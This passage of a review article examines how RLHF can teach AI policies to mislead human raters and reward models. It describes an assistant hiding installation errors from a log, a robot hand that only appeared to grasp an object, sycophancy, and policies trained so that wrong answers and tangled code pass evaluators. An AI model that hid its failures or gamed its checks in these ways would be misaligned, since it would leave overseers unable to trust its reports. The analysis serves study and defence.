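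*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarizes a definition by Ward and colleagues that takes a middle position. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. The test is whether the alternative would be just as good if the outcome were guaranteed. If a rater were certain to approve the program, a policy rewarded only for approval would gain nothing by claiming 20 passed tests, so approval is the reason for the claim. The test does not measure the policy's inner life. Water can mislead a viewer by bending light, but it does not do so intentionally under this definition, because it bends light whether or not anyone is looking.

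The objection is therefore strong when a response misleads judges by accident, and weaker when training favored responses because of their effect on judges. The broader definition of persuasion covers both cases, so calling a response persuasive does not imply that the policy was scheming.

### How people differ from a scoring function

Unlike a fixed reward model, people do not always give the same response the same score. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets of human ratings for pairs in which the same person had rated very similar material. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20 percent of pairs in one dataset and 36 percent in the other. In an extreme case, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

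People also disagree with one another and with the developers who hire them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes early work in which researchers choosing the best of four responses agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. They agreed with their paid raters only 38 or 46 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 25 percent by chance.

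Random inconsistency in human ratings makes it harder to find what sways raters by trial and error. If raters approve one wording 55 percent of the time and another 50 percent, detecting the difference takes about 1,560 verdicts on each wording at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. But some inconsistency follows a pattern. One of Ghafouri and colleagues' raters gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls, although the requests differed mainly in technical phrasing. If many raters respond to phrasing in the same way, training can exploit that tendency.

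Raters also learn, so a trick that worked once can stop working. Someone who discovers one invented quotation may check the next. Raters may also tire, although *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no sign of it within a session. Judges who picked the more human-looking of two documents made nearly the same choices in the early, middle and late parts of their sessions. They might still tire over a full day of harder work.

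Unlike a reward model, a person can also ask follow-up questions. Their questions may expose a weak answer, but each reply is another chance to persuade them.

### What a search against people would cost

Consider a reinforcement-learning run that uses 64 prompts per step, samples 8 responses to each, and lasts 1,000 steps:

$$64 \times 8 \times 1{,}000 = 512{,}000 \text{ verdicts}$$

At one minute per verdict, that is about 8,500 hours of human work. At $15 an hour it would cost $128,000, and 200 people working in parallel would need about 43 hours. A large developer could afford this, so the number of verdicts alone does not make a direct search impossible.

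The time required grows quickly when judgments are hard. At the three and ten minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed, the same run would take 25,600 and about 85,000 hours, respectively, and each new run would require new verdicts. The tasks on which people are easiest to mislead are often those that take longest to check, so a direct search takes the most time where it might do the most harm.

In most of a policy's search for highly rated behavior, a learned reward model stands in for human raters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes an early example in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. Making those choices took less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience, with the learned reward scoring what people did not. Such training can exploit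 people's weaknesses only through the reward model. One rater's quirks have little influence on a model trained on many raters, so the training probably favors tactics that work on many people.

The calculation assumes that somebody pays for each verdict. Users of a product give feedback without charge, so cost offers much less protection there.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A judge can reason perfectly well and still reward the wrong behavior if some of what happened is out of view. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. Let G(s) be the true value of a full sequence of events s, and let o(s) be the part that the rater sees. The rater forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what might have happened and judges by the expected value:

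$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Ordinary RLHF trains the policy to maximize this apparent value. The rater's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behavior, each relative to a reference policy such as the truly best one:

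- **Deceptive inflation** raises the overestimation error and also raises the apparent value.
- **Overjustification** lowers the underestimation error but also lowers the true value.

Deceptive inflation can occur when an assistant installs software and reports through a log. In one example, a successful installation is worth 10, a failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error message is worth −7. If the installation succeeds half the time, reporting errors honestly is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average, and hiding them is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 7 = 1.5.

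When the assistant hides an error, the rater sees an empty log and may think the assistant never attempted the installation, which is worth 0. If the rater sees only a 20 percent chance that the log hides a failure, the empty log appears to be worth 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 4.3, so training favors it. Honesty looks better only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

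Overjustification can occur when success is silent. Suppose another package installs correctly 80 percent of the time. Success is again worth 10 and a reported failure −5, but the assistant can produce a long success report, and reading it lowers the value of success by 2. The quiet installation is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and the wordy one 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 5.4. A suspicious rater who thinks silence has only a 30 percent chance of meaning success values it at 3. The quiet installation then appears to be worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, so training favors the wordy one, which the rater judges correctly but which is a worse service.

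More trust in an empty log does not solve this, because the right action does not look best at any level of trust. If the rater believes an empty log means a 90 percent chance of success, skipping the installation and leaving the log empty looks best, with an apparent value of 9. The quiet installation has an apparent value of only 6.2 because it sometimes produces an error message.

Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always look the same to the rater. They prove that at least one of the two problems must then occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference grows. That means overestimation must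 rise, underestimation must fall, or both.

The theory treats the rater's beliefs as fixed, but real raters can become more suspicious. A rater who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, though Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. In economics, Bayesian persuasion is the study of rational judges who understand how someone selects their information.

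If developers knew what raters believed, they could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters and got the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attribute one of the successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal the downside of suppressing them.

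### The robot hand

The best-known case of a policy exploiting a rater's limited view is the robot hand that Gao and colleagues mention. In OpenAI's 2017 work, people watched videos of a simulated robot meant to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to hold it.

The flat video gave viewers little information about depth, so more judgments from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the trick. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The robot had learned a hand position that people approved of, and nothing in the account suggests that it had any concept of a viewer.

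### Large experiments on persuasion

Most evidence about how strongly language models influence people comes from studies of deliberate persuasion. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models talked with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference between their final agreement and that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

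The team also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At the study's average of nine minutes each, those conversations took about 8,400 hours, roughly as many as the direct search calculated above. The team could then use the model to pick the most promising of 12 or 20 candidate replies to send at each turn, without asking anyone. This is best-of-n sampling rather than reinforcement learning.

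Choosing among 12 replies with a reward model added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of openly available models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Replies chosen to score well with a reward model can therefore change real people's minds. But the search was mild, with a KL divergence of about 1.6 per reply by the best-of-n formula. A much stronger search might instead have found replies that exploited the reward model's errors.

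Selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. When the team told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The team estimated that combining the most persuasive conditions would increase the shift in opinion from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16.0 percent to 29.7 percent.

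The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making many claims. When the team told one model to fabricate information, its share of inaccurate claims rose, but it did not become more persuasive. The number of checkable claims was a much better predictor of persuasion than personal tailoring, which added less than half a point.

A successor study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test with real money, a model also raised more than canvassers did for a charity the canvassers had raised funds for before.

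The models' advantage depended on volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team held a model to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that was inaccurate.

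Among participants recontacted five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline matters for politics but offers little protection in RLHF, where raters give their verdicts within minutes and those verdicts stay in the training data.

These studies measure opinions on policy questions, which usually have no correct answer, and they use models instructed to persuade. They show that people respond to large amounts of plausible information, but not how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. Measuring that requires comparing human verdicts with known answers before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did.

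### More time, evidence and critiques

If raters are the weak point, developers can try to help them judge better, most obviously by giving them more time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time were better at judging whether sources were relevant and trustworthy. However, those who had a language model available throughout scored 34 percent on trustworthiness, compared with 44 percent for those without one. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people relied too heavily on AI advice more often when it came before their own answer than when it came afterwards.

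Time spent researching an answer can also increase misplaced confidence in it. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants were allowed to check GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were wrong. In another experiment, showing arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

Warnings also have a weak record. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products. About 61 percent of participants chose a promoted product when they had no warning, compared with 55.5 percent when the products were labeled "Sponsored" and participants were told about the promotion in advance. This difference could be due to chance.

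*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed study of tools for raters. In it, people checked the facts in sentences from AI answers. Two other studies tested debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known facts about science and technology. In the debate and adviser rows below, "without help" means the judges' accuracy before they heard any arguments.

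| Help | Task | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote instead of one rater | Fact-checking | 75.1% | 80.6% |
| Practice | Fact-checking | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Fact-checking, 280 difficult cases | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| One AI adviser, assigned a side at random | COVID-19 claims | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate | COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% |
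| Debate | Science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate and a weighted vote among judges | Science and technology | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the fact-checking study, evidence alone helped raters when the assistant had reached the right verdict and did not hurt them when it had reached the wrong one. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, raters followed it too often on cases it had got wrong. Once raters had practice, evidence no longer measurably helped them, and adding the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

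Written critiques can also either help or mislead raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to point out errors in code. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers. But the models also invented bugs, which could lead a rater to abandon a correct verdict. People working with the models found about as many bugs as the models alone and invented fewer.

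### Debate

A rater who hears from a single adviser has little protection when the adviser is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the right answer kept it in only 49 percent of 140 sessions when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Advisers arguing for the right answer had more success, as judges who started with the wrong one switched in 75 percent of 83 sessions.

In a debate, the judge also hears from an opponent who has a reason to expose false claims. Judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with a single adviser. For judges skeptical of mainstream views, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

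Carro and colleagues' final figure of 57.6 percent is only 7.6 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The gain of 16 points matters more than that final level, because they chose topics on which about half the judges would begin with a false general belief. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

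The format of a debate probably matters. Jain and colleagues tried a one-turn debate, showing raters two opposing sets of evidence and reasoning. This worked less well than showing evidence alone. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges could question either side over three rounds.

The debaters in these studies were existing models following instructions and were not trained on the judges' verdicts. Training on those verdicts would reward each debater for exposing its opponent's errors, but also for making any false argument that the opponent failed to rebut and the judge believed.

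## Errors that reward models learn from their raters

A reward model learns its raters' mistaken judgments along with their correct ones, so a policy trained on it can mislead people even if nobody reads its responses during training. In this case, the responses that exploit the reward model's errors would also persuade human raters.

### Three responses compared

Consider three responses to the same question, measured by the probability of approval:

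| Response | R* | R-human | R-train | Model-only error (R-train − R-human) | Inherited error (R-human − R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Smooth wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

A policy that maximizes R-train will produce the gibberish. Suppose the developers notice, collect more comparisons and train a reward model that predicts raters perfectly, so that R-train equals R-human in every row. The gibberish's R-train score drops from 0.95 to 0.05, but the smooth wrong answer's drops only from 0.85 to 0.80, still above the honest answer's 0.70. The policy now writes smooth wrong answers, which raises raters' approval from 5 to 80 percent but true quality only from 0 to 0.10.

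If the developers instead improve the raters until R-human equals R*, but the reward model keeps its model-only errors, the smooth wrong answer's score falls to 0.15. The gibberish still scores highest, at 0.90. The honest answer scores highest only if the developers fix both the raters' errors and the model-only errors.

A KL penalty that blocks gibberish may hardly discourage a smooth wrong answer. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the honest answer scores 0.85 above the reference response, the smooth wrong answer 1.73 and the gibberish 2.94. If the starting policy already gives the smooth wrong answer 5 percent of the time, making it almost certain gains 0.89 points over the honest answer, while the penalty at InstructGPT's strength is only 0.02 × ln 20, or about 0.06 points. Gibberish would gain 2.1 points, but the penalty for a 500-token string of the kind considered earlier would be about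 69.

Reward models can also misjudge fluent responses that people judge correctly. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, paired similar prompts that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for, and checked whether a reward model scored the right answer above the answer to the other prompt. Reward models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, did so 53.6 percent of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers, who judged 100 examples themselves, chose correctly 82.8 percent of the time.

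### How training amplifies raters' bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when biased ratings make a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user has expressed a false belief, so a response can either agree with the user or correct the mistake. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, weak optimization changes that probability by approximately

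$$\Delta p \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, and the bars denote average rewards over the starting policy's own responses. Suppose the starting policy agrees with 30 percent of false beliefs, agreement earns 0.2 more reward on average, and β is 0.5. Agreement then rises by about 8 percentage points. If the policy initially agrees with only 1 percent of false beliefs, the same reward gap adds less than half a percentage point. The bias therefore has much less effect on a policy that rarely agrees with false beliefs at the start.

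The reward gap depends on how strongly raters prefer each response as well as how often. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. Nine win 60 percent of the time, and the tenth, which is crude flattery, wins 1 percent of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54 percent of all comparisons. But a Bradley–Terry reward model fits the log odds, which average (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the agreeing answers get a lower average reward than the correction. Weak optimization would then make the policy slightly less sycophantic, but strong optimization would make it more sycophantic because nine of the agreeing answers still outscore the correction.

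For each of many factual questions, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

They conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from a failure of reward modeling. Their theory assumes this conclusion by giving the reward model unlimited data. The experiment cannot confirm it because no raters judged the same answers, so some of the measured gap could be error that only the reward model makes. They also conjecture that raters who write their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because a person who holds a false belief will prefer an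 answer that shares it. If so, having other people label the responses would reduce the error that the reward model learns from raters.

### Sycophancy in human preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They used a language model to label the responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. But the effects were small, with no feature changing the probability that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

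The team then compared people with the reward model used to train Anthropic's assistant Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception to a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, and also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

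One would expect this shared pattern if the reward model had inherited its raters' errors, although it had also learned from AI judgments about harmlessness. Some of its errors did not come from a lack of knowledge, since the same model selected truthful responses more often when Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a request for truthful answers. The team also drew 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic response about 75 percent of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so only about 25 percent of the time, when no truthful response was available.

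*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from Meta, finds a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. A language model graded how far each response validated the user's claim. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes by users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries.

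Much of this preference is appropriate. For valid factual claims, the margin was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, it was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward model could therefore inherit a strong bias from one group of people and almost none from another.

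Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset with many valid claims can train a reward model to favor agreement in general, even if raters preferred agreement for the right reasons. If the reward model then rewards agreement with a false claim that the raters would have rejected, the error is only in the reward model. Sycophancy in a trained policy therefore does not by itself show that raters like flattery.

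### Five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Measuring the errors that reward models make but people don't requires judgments from both on the same responses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected these judgments for five features that language models tend to overuse: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each feature, they built 100 counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of answers that differ mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, which kept the side effects of rewriting from favoring either one. In one example for jargon, a sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

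Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions required knowledge of language-processing research. Four reward models then scored the same pairs. They had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public collection of comparisons. The last column of the table below interprets the results in terms of model-only and inherited error.

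| Feature | People preferred the exaggerated version | Reward models preferred it | Disagreement between them | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | At least 26% | Mostly model-only |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% | Mostly model-only |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% | Over 50% | Model-only relative to experts |
| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% | About 15% | Inherited, if it is an error |
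| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often | About 40% | Mixed |

On average, the reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people on 39.4 percent of pairs. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and clearly positive for a reward model (+0.36).

Some disagreement would occur by chance. If people and reward models chose independently at the rates shown for jargon, they would disagree on about 49 percent of pairs, so a reward model's choice barely predicted what people would choose. For structure, independent choices at 89.5 percent each would produce about 19 percent disagreement, not far above the observed 15, so the observed figure is low mostly because both usually preferred lists. The human verdicts were also noisy, with 72 to 86 percent agreement depending on the feature, so even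 a perfect reward model would not have matched every majority.

Favoring length and jargon is mostly an error of the reward model alone, since people usually rejected the exaggerated versions. The preference for jargon may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one of the two contained it. They may have been choosing the more informative answer, which happened to be more technical. A reward model that learned to reward the vocabulary itself would then overrate jargon that adds nothing.

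The reward models' preference for vague answers is harder to classify. By the researchers' verdicts, it is clearly an error of the models alone, but ordinary raters might not have noticed that a broad answer to a research question lacked substance. If the raters who supplied the training data approved of such answers, the models learned part of the error from them. The same uncertainty applies to the other features to some degree, because the people in the experiment did not supply the training data.

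The reward models appear to have learned their preference for structure from raters, who chose the structured response 65.5 percent of the time in the training sample when only one of the two had structure. But the study measured only what people preferred, not true quality, and lists may make some answers easier to use. For sycophancy, the reward models and people had similar overall rates but disagreed on individual pairs, which suggests that the models learned how often people like agreement but not in which cases they like it.

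Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on rejected responses rewritten to exaggerate a feature, each paired with a better response. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, the features on which the reward models had disagreed with people most. It also fell by 3 points for length and rose by 4 to 5 points for structure and sycophancy, but these three changes could be due to chance.

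### Corrections that move the error

Correcting for one feature can also make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a current Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The strongest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each of three penalty levels, one of which was zero.

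| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes. One plausible explanation is that a policy trained to be brief drops its hedges, and reward models tend to reward the resulting confidence.

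This could replace an error that only the reward model makes with one it learns from its raters. People in the *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* experiment usually rejected padding, but a rater who doesn't know the answer may have no way to tell that a short, confident reply is wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not collect human judgments of the new responses, so this is a conjecture.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the test data, the reward model and the correction the same and changes only the starting policy. This changes the outcome but none of the test scores.

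Lamparth and colleagues applied a published method for removing length bias to five reward models. When responses to all prompts were pooled, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of those four the new bias was stronger than the original. The team also surveyed 30 works on correcting bias, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

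### Misleading people through an automatic reward

If a training reward copies human weaknesses, a policy trained on it should also become better at misleading people who had no part in the training. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge responses from policies before and after reinforcement learning, using 250 questions from each of the two tasks. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer about a passage, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to check each program. The evaluators did not know which policy had produced each response.

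For question answering, the team tried two reward models, one trained on verdicts on arguments for this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The programming policy earned reward by passing two simple tests.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
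| Question answering, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setting. The last column gives the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, for questions the policy got wrong both before and after training. This rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming.

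Carelessness does not explain the increase. Evaluators of passages used the full three minutes in both conditions. Evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for it.

The evaluators' tests were often of the kind the policy had learned to pass. In one case, an incorrect program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The starting policy's incorrect program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its mistake was easy to find because the program was clearly organized. Trained policies generally wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made evaluators rely more on testing. The programming reward was not a learned model, but it had the same weakness as human checking because it used only a few simple tests.

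As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had with the flawed rewards. In question answering, this reward covered only the chosen answer, so the explanations stayed unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. The comparison suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more persuasive. Developers who chose between policies by human approval alone could therefore pick the less accurate one.

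### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the question-answering result to training on shortened passages and to a reward model that was given no passage at all. The full passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the policy received only about the first 480. A language model they used to compare the full and shortened passages classified about 88 percent of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. In their reruns of the original setup, the policy chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

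The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Correctness now rose along with the reward, from about 50 percent (chance) to about 70 percent.

A further run used the newer model and the reasoning but again withheld the passages. Correctness stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passages therefore accounts for most of the gain in correctness, but the original decline may also have depended on the older model or the prompts.

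The replication covered only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators. About 30 percent of the policy's answers were still wrong, and nobody measured whether its wrong answers had become more convincing. The original programming setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense code, but even the critics doubted that this explained most of the programming result.

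Wen's team replied that they had deliberately built the flaws into the reward. They had not prompted the policy to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded it for deceiving evaluators. They argued that fooling a reward model that lacks the passage is different enough from fooling a person who has it to make the effect on people unintended. They accepted that leading companies can train on long passages but said many others cannot.

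Neither side disputes that the human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained, or that training did not use their verdicts. The experiment still shows that a policy can learn to mislead people by optimizing an automatic reward. It also suggests that this is most likely when the policy cannot find the right answer and the reward cannot check it. Leading models in 2026 can easily read a 5,000-token passage, but they also work on problems that neither they nor their raters can reliably check. The question-answering result is poor evidence of how often well-designed RLHF has this effect, and the programming result is somewhat stronger evidence.

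### Tests that separate the two kinds of error

A developer who sees the training reward rise can take a sample of the new policy's responses and have them judged again in different ways. Applied to the responses in the first table, each test would give roughly these results:

| Test | Gibberish (R-train 0.95) | Smooth wrong answer (R-train 0.85) | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters under normal conditions | 0.05 | 0.80 | Mistakes that the new raters share with the old ones |
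| Raters with unlimited time and sources | 0 | 0.10 | Mistakes that even careful people cannot find |
| An independently trained reward model | Probably low | Probably about 0.80 | Mistakes that both reward models learned from people or share for other reasons |

Fresh raters measure R-human on the policy's current responses. If their approval rate is well below the reward model's prediction, the difference is model-only error. With 400 responses, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so this check can detect only large gaps. The new raters should resemble the original ones and follow the same instructions, or a difference in taste could look like an error in the reward model.

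New raters who closely resemble the original ones and work under similar conditions may make similar mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes shifts in raters' state as another source of bias that a reward model can learn. New raters could share such a shift, and the test would then not detect the resulting bias.

Giving raters unlimited time helps measure inherited error. Developers can have one group judge responses under normal limits and a second group judge the same responses with all the time and sources they need. Lower approval from the second group suggests that raters miss mistakes under normal limits. But extra time helps only if people can find and understand the relevant evidence, and Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after checking them online. A program or experiment that can establish the right answer is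 a better guide to R* than any group of raters.

The easiest check is to score every response with a second, independently trained reward model. A large disagreement between the two models suggests that at least one has an error its raters would not make, although it does not show which. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because both models may have learned the same mistake from their raters. Models can also share errors that did not come from raters, as when the separately pretrained models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested shared a bias toward lists that their raters did not have. The second model would be more likely to expose errors learned from raters if it were trained on labels from experts with more time.

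All of these tests need responses from the trained policy, since a fixed test set may contain none of the tricks the policy has learned. To check a correction to a reward model, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the corrected model, by best-of-n sampling or a short period of reinforcement learning. Developers should then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, even if they meant to change only one of them.

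Inspecting a policy's internal activity cannot yet replace these checks. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads this activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the policy that had learned to mislead evaluators through ordinary reward.

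## When the judge is itself a language model

Instead of training a reward model, developers can prompt a general language model to grade responses or play a user. Such a judge resembles both a reward model and a human rater. Its weights stay fixed, so a policy can search it for errors. But it also reads arguments and gives reasons for its verdicts, so a bad response might mislead it into approving.

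### A test for persuasion and exploitation

One way to tell persuasion from exploitation is to ask whether the same text would sway a person who can do the judging task well, given enough time. This person sees everything in the judge's prompt, including any instructions about what to trust, and nothing else. If the text would sway them, it persuades the judge; otherwise, it exploits a weakness of the judge.

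The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found would not persuade any competent person, so it exploits the reward models that prefer it. They contrast it with long or flattering responses, which are harder to classify because they may seem more thorough even to a careful reader.

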